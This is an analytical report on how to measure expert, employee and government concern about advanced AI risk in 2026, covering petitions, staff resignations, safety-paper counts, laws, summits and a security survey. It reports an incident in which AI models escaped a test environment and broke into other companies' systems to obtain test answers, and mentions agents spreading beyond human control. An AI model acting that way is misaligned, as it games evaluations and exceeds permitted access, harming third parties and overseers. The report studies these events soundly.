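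These figures also cover employees in general, not just experts. LinkedIn headcounts include lawyers and sales staff, and the signatories include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Support among researchers could be far higher than 4%. Mowshowitz notes that the share was much larger among the best-known people, and the list includes the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, along with Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders. A signature list can come close to a full count of a group that small. The list is good evidence that many of the people who run frontier research want the option of slowing down, but it doesn't reliably measure the views of the thousands who work for them.

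Several observers nevertheless read the list as proof of a consensus. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus" among rival companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), America's AI architects were "converging on a chilling consensus". The list shows that some people at competing companies agree, but not that most employees within each company do, since at least 90% of Anthropic's employees and an even larger share at the other two had not signed when Trask counted.

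Signing was also fairly low-risk for many staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language. An employee who signs a petition the boss supports risks less than one who signs against the boss's wishes, so the signature is weaker evidence of strong conviction. Some people still saw a risk, as 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) in akrolsmir's copy did not give their names.

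### The warnings of September 2026

The July statement followed several months of unsettling news from the companies. Axios lists the main events. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June, it called for a globally coordinated way to pause and disclosed that its AI system Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them.

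The next wave of warnings began in early September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September, and three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his view that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Ball published an essay about AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks outside human control.

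On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also claimed that the people who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity "by the end of the decade".

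Three Anthropic colleagues publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI will kill all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

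In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) restated Hubinger's estimate as over 10% "this decade". Hubinger's estimate covered the ten years from September 2026, but the 2020s had little more than three years left, so this version makes the forecast considerably more alarming. Coxon did set the end of the decade as his deadline, but he gave no probability, so combining his deadline with Hubinger's 10% produces a forecast that neither man made.

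By 10 September the warnings had spread beyond current staff. Chivers reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano had co-written an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei.

Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him, and on 12 September he published his essay. In it he argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI, and proposes three steps:

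1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because coordination between competitors can be illegal.
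3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, responded favourably. In November, Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation.

Coxon and Amodei agree more about the danger than about what to do. Coxon thinks the world may need a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Both had signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks earlier, which shows that people can sign the same sentence while disagreeing about policy.

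Hubinger, Pachocki and Ball had also signed it, so adding the September warnings to the July signatures counts five people twice. The September statements gave more detail about these people's views but were not evidence that more people held them.

### Why the warnings came when they did

New evidence is one explanation, and it fits best where people say what changed their minds. Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent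 of acceleration, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Both men were reacting to a documented event, and Amodei had previously opposed in public a position close to his new one.

New evidence does less to explain Coxon's central claim that people in the industry were already afraid but played down their fear in public. If he is right, things changed partly because people became freer to speak. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". Some feared retaliation. By the summer of 2026, chief scientists and a chief executive had signed a public statement about losing control of AI, so an employee who voiced the same worry risked much less.

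Field's anonymous interviews support this explanation, because most interviewees already ranked automating AI research among the most serious risks a year before Coxon resigned. Public warnings can increase while private opinion stays the same, so the number of warnings is a poor measure of how fast concern is growing.

Freedom to speak is also only part of the explanation, because people had spoken before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements since 2023. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could talk about the risks, and put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days.

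Lichtenberg attributes part of the difference to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres earlier in 2026. He also describes an availability cascade, a term used by the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right or that experts had come to agree with him.

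Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of using warnings to exaggerate the power of their products, which could raise their valuations and attract rules that favour established firms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. A limit that binds every company could help whichever one is ahead, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

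This explanation doesn't fit Coxon well. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. The explanation is harder to rule out for executives. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the prospectus Anthropic published for investors in October mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger, and makes recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan. Apart from the embedded evaluators, the company would pace its work only if the whole industry did.

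The prospectus counts against the simplest version of the hype theory. If Anthropic were using extinction to impress investors, it would most likely stress the risk in the document written for them. But the prospectus also suggests that the company will not sacrifice much on its own to act on its concern. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI. He says it worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits while its leaders were warning of danger.

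An executive's insistence that everyone slow down together does not show whether the executive is sincere. A sincere executive would ask for this out of a belief that slowing alone would hand the lead to someone more reckless, but a cynical one would also ask for it, to keep the lead. A better test is what a company does to its own disadvantage without waiting for rivals. So far, the only part of Amodei's plan that meets this test is his commitment on evaluators.

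New evidence was probably the main reason the executives changed their minds, since they dated the change to particular events. For employees, greater freedom to speak seems to have mattered at least as much as new evidence. Commercial interest may have influenced what the executives proposed more than it influenced whether they were worried.

### Replies, dissent and rival statements

Some commentators objected to the warnings without disputing the risk. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, was less surprised by Coxon than by Hubinger's reply. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport), he recalls that in 2023 a former OpenAI engineer was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. A failed forecast is a reason to ask insiders for their track record, though it does not refute a later forecast. Axios took insiders seriously because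 they see unreleased models, but conceded that their warnings were too vague to validate.

Chinese officials attacked the motive behind Amodei's proposals. He had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Beijing called the proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global governance of AI. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, because he thought China would catch up. The Chinese complaint does point to a real difficulty in Amodei's plan, which asks China to cooperate in an arrangement partly meant to keep it behind. But the officials' statements are little evidence of what Chinese scientists think of the risk. Two prominent Chinese scientists, Yi Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang,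 signed the extinction statement in 2023.

Dissent among researchers takes at least two forms. LeCun rejects the danger itself, and has argued that language models lack the understanding and planning that a takeover would require and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who wrote a well-known critique of large language models, object to making such dangers the priority. In a joint reply to the 2023 pause letter, they argued that hypothetical future dangers distract from harms that companies already cause, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. They wanted regulation to begin straight away, so the absence of their signatures does not show that they opposed early action.

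Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, a rival letter led by Microsoft defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison reports that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon, and reads it as an attempt to prevent restrictions justified on safety grounds. The letter also makes a safety argument, that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI later signed the letter and also endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. The two statements do not explicitly contradict each other, but slowing frontier development would be harder if the most capable models were free to download.

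The closest thing to a direct counter-petition was a July 2023 letter from BCS, the British professional body for computing, which called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it, almost exactly as many as had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by 2 August 2026. No one knows how many people declined to sign in either case.

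## Measuring attention in research and government

Most people who work on AI never sign a public letter, but researchers publish papers, and officials hold hearings, pass laws and sign declarations. These can be counted, and the totals have risen steeply. They show where people spend their time, but learning what those people want done requires reading what they wrote.

### Counting AI safety papers

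Anyone who counts AI safety papers has to decide which papers qualify. There are three common methods:

- Keyword search picks out papers that contain chosen words. It is cheap and easy to repeat, but "alignment" is also a technical term in genetics and machine translation, and a paper about AI systems that cheat on tests may never use the word "safety".
- A classifier is a program, now often a language model, that reads each title and abstract and assigns the paper to a category. It copes better with varied vocabulary, but its output depends on how the analyst defined the categories.
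- Citation analysis starts from papers known to be about safety and adds those that cite them or that they cite. It can find relevant work whatever words the author used, but it tends to miss new papers that few people have cited yet.

The definition of safety affects the count as much as the counting method does. In the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual collection of statistics, "responsible AI" covers fairness, transparency and privacy as well as safety. A count of responsible-AI papers would therefore include a study of biased hiring software.

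*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the most detailed recent count, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers by title and abstract. The sample included every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). AI safety was a separate category from truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities, so papers on invented facts or racial bias did not count as safety.

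| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Figures from different counts are not directly comparable. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports a Georgetown University study which found that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 addressed safety and related topics. The conference count gives only 0.7% for 2019 to 2022. Comparing Georgetown's 2% with the conference count's 8.3% for 2026 would suggest a fourfold rise, but the conference count alone shows a rise of about twelvefold.

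The number of safety papers can also grow without safety getting any more of the field's attention. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 safety papers in one year and 3,000 a few years later, while the total number of AI papers triples from 50,000 to 150,000:

- Before: 1,000 / 50,000 = 2%
- After: 3,000 / 150,000 = 2%

A headline could truthfully announce that safety research had tripled, but safety would still be one AI paper in fifty.

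The share of accepted papers that were about safety also rose at the three conferences. They accepted 111 times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019, but only 4.4 times as many papers overall. If safety's share had stayed at its 2019 level, they would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999, so the growth of the field explains very little of the increase.

The 25-fold growth in safety's share since 2019 is a less reliable figure, because the 2019 count is only nine papers. If the model had missed another nine that year, the growth would be about 12-fold. The rise from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026 is more reliable, but it could partly reflect a change in where people publish. Much safety research appears in preprints, workshops and blog posts, which the count leaves out. If the researchers behind that work began submitting to conferences, the share would rise even if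 no one new took up the subject.

### Money, writing tools and motives

Most of the growth in safety papers came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. Funding may have contributed, but dedicated safety money cannot directly explain most of the rise. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the analysts' list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers the analysts could retrieve did, or 16%. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations, too few to change this conclusion. Among philanthropic funders, the safety papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy, which also helped pay for ESPAI, most often. It appears in 120 papers, and the next-largest funder appears in ten.

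AI-assisted writing also inflates paper counts, but the growth in safety papers' share more likely came from the arrival of capable chatbots, which gave researchers something new to study. The conferences accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions throughout, so more submissions meant more accepted papers. If AI tools let every author write twice as many papers, the number of safety papers would double but their share would stay the same. The share would rise only if the tools helped safety researchers more than other researchers. They could, because many safety experiments consist of prompting a finished model and recording what it does, which is easier to automate than training a new model. But the share grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do much research by themselves.

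A safety paper is also weak evidence that its author is worried. Nearly half of the 2,328 safety papers are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or alignment training (teaching a model to behave as its developers intend). A scientist may study interpretability out of curiosity, and a company may work on alignment training because it needs the chatbot it sells to follow instructions. Only 34 of the papers deal mainly with scheming and deception, and only three with biological risk.

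ESPAI surveys authors at some of the same conferences, so it provides a partial check on whether attention to safety tracks concern. Between 2022 and 2023 the two moved in opposite directions, as safety's share of accepted papers rose by more than half and respondents' mean estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome fell.

### Counting mentions, hearings, bills and laws

The crudest measure of government attention to AI is how often it comes up in legislative debates. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of the 2025 AI Index, reports that this number was still rising across 75 major countries. Mentions that dismiss AI risk count the same as calls for a ban, so a rise doesn't necessarily show growing concern.

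Hearings take more effort to organise, so they are a better sign that a legislature takes a subject seriously. The number of witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023, and was 102 in 2025. Stanford HAI describes this as twentyfold growth since 2017, but the number has fallen 22% since 2023. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% in the 2017–18 Congress to 37% in the current one, while academia's share fell from 26% to 15%.

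A bill needs only a sponsor, so bills are a poor guide to what a whole legislature wants. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by the legislation-tracking company MultiState, counts 634 AI bills introduced in American states in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. The number of bills nearly doubled, while the number of laws enacted rose 45%, from 99 to 144. Stanford HAI counts 131 state laws for 2024 and 150 for 2025, a 15% rise. It includes a law only if the final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", and trackers with different rules can report different growth rates.

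Countries in the G20 group of large economies passed 11 national AI-related laws in 2025 and none in 2016. According to Our World in Data (2026), the count combines automated searches of legislative websites with AI analysis of the texts and manual checks. It includes each law once, however many AI provisions the law contains, and excludes rules that regulators make without a new law. China, for example, has a single law in the count over ten years, although its regulators finalised compulsory labels for AI-generated content in March 2025.

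Stanford HAI also counts US federal regulations on AI, which rose from one in 2016 to 58 in 2025. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58. Several of those were orders to remove restrictions on AI, so the count can rise even while the government is deregulating.

### Coding each item

To use these records as evidence about early prevention, an analyst can read each item and give it one of three codes:

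- **For:** it creates, funds or promises a preemptive measure against serious AI harm.
- **Against:** it removes, blocks or delays such a measure.
- **Neutral:** it does neither. This includes promoting AI, governing the state's own use of it, and punishing harms that already happen.

The analyst should classify each item by what its text requires, even if its title or its sponsor's speeches suggest something else. The analyst should also note whether the item is binding and which harm it addresses. Two people should classify each item separately and compare results, because many cases are debatable.

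Six American measures from 2025, all described by Stanford HAI, show how much a plain count hides:

| Measure | What it does | Code |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Makes developers of large models disclose safety protocols and report incidents | For |
| Take It Down Act | Makes it a crime to share intimate images without consent, including AI fakes | Neutral |
| April executive order on education | Brings AI into schools and teacher training | Neutral |
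| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Limits government restrictions on computing, but requires risk policies where AI controls critical infrastructure | Mixed |
| January executive order on "barriers" to AI | Replaces President Biden's order on safe AI and tells agencies to suspend or rescind conflicting actions | Against |
| December executive order on state laws | Sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Against |

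Each of these six examples would add one to a tally of official action on AI, but only one clearly supports early prevention, though the examples are not a representative sample. The Montana law shows why it can help to code a law's provisions separately. Texas's AI law lost most of its obligations on private companies before it passed, so coding its first draft would greatly overstate the enacted law's support for prevention.

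A large share of real bills would be neutral on extinction risk. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, found that the largest group of state AI bills in 2025, at 20%, dealt with how public agencies buy, use and oversee AI. An agency that lists its own software may be governing well without taking any position on whether AI could cause extinction.

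### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The four AI summits show a similar gap between signatures and content. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and the governments agreed to work together to identify the risks. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further, promising to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below a stated threshold.

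The emphasis changed with the 2025 Paris declaration, which Stanford HAI describes as a text on inclusive and ethical AI. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) calls the New Delhi meeting of February 2026 a decisive shift from hazards toward spreading AI's benefits. The New Delhi text calls for secure and trustworthy AI, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that it contains no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities.

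| Summit | Who signed | Who declined | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No country that attended | For, though with few specific measures |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, and 16 companies made safety commitments | China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement | For |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries | The US and Britain | Neutral |
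| New Delhi, 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations at first, including the US and China | No major AI power | Neutral |

The number of countries signing tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, but the texts moved away from preventing catastrophe over the same period. The New Delhi declaration justifies secure AI as a way to build trust and increase economic and social benefits, which a government can support without believing that AI endangers anyone. The New Delhi total also depends on the date. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 signatories, and the later *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian government reference site Vikaspedia, gives 91.

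Refusals to sign are just as hard to interpret. The United States declined to sign in Paris, where Vice President Vance had shifted the emphasis from safety to opportunity. Britain also declined, but a government spokesperson complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security. The table records both countries as having declined, even though the United States wanted less talk of risk and Britain wanted more attention to at least one kind of risk. Nor does the United States' signature in New Delhi show that it had become more worried, because signing that declaration would not have required it to give anything up.

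### What the International AI Safety Report commits governments to

The Bletchley summit also produced the International AI Safety Report, which people sometimes cite as a statement agreed by governments. The governments at the summit asked for the report, Britain commissioned it, and Britain's AI Security Institute hosts its secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one person to an advisory panel.

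Panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* advise the chair on the content and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the British government's list of members. They do not approve the text for their governments. Bengio and colleagues state that the independent experts had full discretion over the content. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI report's arrangement protects the scientists from political pressure, but it means that no government has accepted the conclusions.

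The report therefore has contributors and nominators, but not signatories like those of a petition or treaty. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any supporting government. The list of participants shows that 29 governments thought a shared summary of the evidence was worth having. Nominating a panel member does not commit China to the view that AI could escape human control, let alone to a policy for preventing it.

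The United States backed the first edition but not the second, and it is missing from IISD's list of the panel's countries. This is good evidence that American support for the project has declined, but not that American officials reject any particular finding.

### The United States in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework under which developers of the most capable AI models can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to the Food and Drug Administration's mandatory approval of medicines before sale, but both the draft and the final order rule out mandatory approval. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government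 Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

Trump faced competing pressures before signing the order. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026), the Trump administration had revoked Biden's AI order on its first day and had generally resisted anything that might slow innovation. Trump planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he said he worried such a policy could dull America's technological edge.

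The order counts as an early prevention measure because it provides for checks before release, but it is voluntary and narrow. Officials decide which models it covers by testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a model that deceived its operators but was poor at hacking could fall outside it. The government was also more willing to compel companies than the order's text suggests. Ten days after the signing, it required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models.

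In Congress, members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
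- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

All three would count as supporting early prevention, and the latter two are much stronger than the June order. But none is law, and the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer. The proposals show that some members of Congress want binding prevention, though they would be evidence about Congress as a whole only if it voted on them.

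President Trump's opposition to a slowdown counts as a position against early prevention, at least for measures that would slow AI development. It is weak evidence of whether he believes the technology is dangerous, since someone could fear AI and still think it safer for the United States to build it before China does.

### Europe and China

The European Union has gone furthest in turning early prevention into binding law. Its AI Act has banned some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of predictive policing, since February 2025. Since August 2025, it has also required developers of general-purpose models to disclose information about them, and to assess and reduce the risks of models that could cause large-scale harm. These duties apply before any disaster, so they count as support for early prevention. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the law.

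China is harder to classify. Its labelling rules are compulsory, but they address deception through AI-generated content, a harm that was already common. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a 13-point plan for international coordination and standards. An analyst would need to code each point separately, because an agreement on technical standards may serve trade as much as safety.

### Why officials act

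Belief in the danger is only one reason to regulate AI, and other reasons explain much of the record at least as well. The June order looks mainly like a security measure. According to Mondaq's commentary, its goal is to strengthen national cybersecurity, and the change of course came because models with new abilities had arrived. Governments have long tried to control technologies that help people break into computer systems. A president could sign such an order while dismissing the idea that machines might take over.

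Voters also give politicians a motive to talk about AI risk. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which only 8% of Americans thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. With midterm elections a month away, even a politician with no opinion about AI risk had good reason to call for human control. Data centres had also become an issue in several major races, so some candidates who attacked AI companies may have been thinking of electricity bills.

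Rivalry with China can lead officials to oppose or support restrictions on AI. Trump rejects a slowdown because of it, even though two thirds of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. It is also a reason to restrict foreign access to American models, which an analyst might record as safety policy. In both cases, officials may be more concerned about who has the technology than about whether anyone can control it.

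An analyst can sometimes separate these motives by looking at what a measure leaves out. An official who fears loss of control should want AI systems tested for deception and attempts to avoid shutdown, as well as for hacking. One who is responding to voters should lose interest when the polls change. A vote that loses a politician money or support is better evidence of belief than a popular speech. The most direct method is to ask officials in confidence, so that they have no reason to tailor their answers to voters.

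### A confidential survey of national security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The researchers sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. They included retired generals and former senior officials from the White House and the Departments of Defense and State.

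The sample represents people in the institute's professional networks better than national security leaders in general. The researchers recruited through those networks and respondents' suggestions, and 85% of respondents dealt with AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. The researchers acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who think AI is an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, supported the project.

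The survey's best-known result is that 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. No single question produced that number. The researchers compared answers to two questions, which they describe as follows:

1. How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050?
2. How much catastrophic risk should society accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership?

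Respondents chose from ranges, such as "below 1%". Only 56 of the 111 gave a definite answer to both questions, partly because 24% of those who answered the second were too uncertain to name a limit. The percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| Estimated risk compared with acceptable risk | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
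| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The 61% combines the first two rows, or 34 people. They are 31% of everyone who took the survey, and nobody knows how the 55 people who did not answer both questions would have compared the two figures. The answers of the nine people in the middle row are also ambiguous. Someone who estimates the risk at 0.1% and would accept 0.9% chose "below 1%" both times, and so counts as "at or above" their limit even though their estimate is far below it. The firmest result is that a large minority, 45% of those who answered both questions, put the risk in a higher range than they would accept.

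The institute's own publications overstate these results. A heading in the report's appendix claims that most experts place the risk "above" their threshold. The press release, Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), gives the 61% figure but omits that it comes from 56 people. It also states that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, when 33% was the median probability that respondents gave. In Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the lead author describes respondents as "very confident" that this will happen, although at least half of them gave it a probability of 33% or less.

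Even so, the survey is some of the best available evidence that people with government experience take the danger seriously in private. Of the respondents, 87% gave loss of control a probability of at least 10%, though the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Only 26% gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people by 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into other companies' systems, so that incident cannot have raised these figures.

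Respondents' most common worry was a traditional security concern, misuse by adversaries. Asked to choose the top three AI threats to the United States, 72% included it, while 39% included humans gradually handing over decisions to AI systems. Respondents were divided on how to weigh the speed of development against safety, with 38% wanting a balance, 32% leaning toward safety and 29% leaning toward speed. They agreed much more about specific limits. Almost all (96%) said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 61% supported arms-control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. The 61% figure is easy to confuse with the one about catastrophe.

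## Checking which early measures experts support

Experts can look united or divided depending on which measure a survey asks about, just as the national security practitioners agreed about nuclear weapons but not about speed. Asking whether experts favour "mitigation" is therefore too vague, because the word can mean anything from a research grant to a worldwide ban.

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in ESPAI, complained to Scientific American that the survey focuses on how much to worry and neglects the question of which policies would reduce the risk. This is largely true of expert surveys on AI. ESPAI does have one question about safety research and one about the speed of progress, and a few other surveys provide some further evidence.

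### Six measures and their costs

| Measure | What it means | What it costs developers |
|---|---|---|
| More safety research | Governments, funders or companies put more money and people into making AI safe | Little if others pay; otherwise researchers and computing power that could have improved products |
| Disclosure and testing | Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, publish safety plans and report incidents | Staff time, some trade secrets and possible embarrassment |
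| Outside audits | Independent evaluators inspect models and check whether the company follows its own safety plan | Access to confidential systems, and findings the company cannot control |
| Power to block a release | A regulator can forbid the launch of a model it judges too dangerous | Delayed or lost sales, and uncertainty for investors |
| Conditional slowing | Developers improve their models more slowly once a stated condition holds, such as a failed safety test or an agreement with rivals | Idle equipment and slower growth, plus any lead over rivals who keep going |
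| A halt | Developers stop training more capable models until the authorities lift the ban | The next generation of products, on which much of a company's value rests |

Unlike the first three measures, the other three restrict the company's freedom to decide what to build and when to sell it, so expert support for them is the hardest test of a claimed consensus on early action.

The order from cheap to expensive is only rough. A short pause can cost less than years of audits. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its model training after its models broke into Hugging Face, without waiting for competitors to pause too. A measure's cost also depends on whether competitors face the same rule. Suppose a regulator holds back a new model for 30 days, and the model would have earned $5 million a day, or $150 million in total. If competitors' models have to wait as long, the company still earns most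 of that money, but a month late. If competitors can sell immediately, the company permanently loses some customers to them.

A survey needs a separate question for each measure, because support for one does not imply support for less demanding ones. A person who wants a halt may dismiss disclosure as a way for companies to look responsible while carrying on as before. Another may support audits because they seem a good alternative to a halt.

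### Research, testing and audits

More safety research is the measure with the best evidence of support among machine-learning researchers. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritise safety research more, almost the same share as in 2022. Grace and colleagues call this "broad agreement", which seems fair, although 70% is well below the share of scientists who agree on settled questions such as human-caused global warming.

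The question was easy to agree with because it did not mention what society would give up. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a harder test, a survey that made 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence choose between two goals. Designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits was the priority for 77%, and pursuing AGI directly was the priority for 23%. Even so, few people would want to argue for an unacceptable balance.

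Researchers have also supported some checks on their own work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. A majority wanted institutions to review machine-learning research for possible harms before publication. Such a review resembles testing a model before release, but it would apply mostly to papers, and the survey predates ChatGPT by three years.

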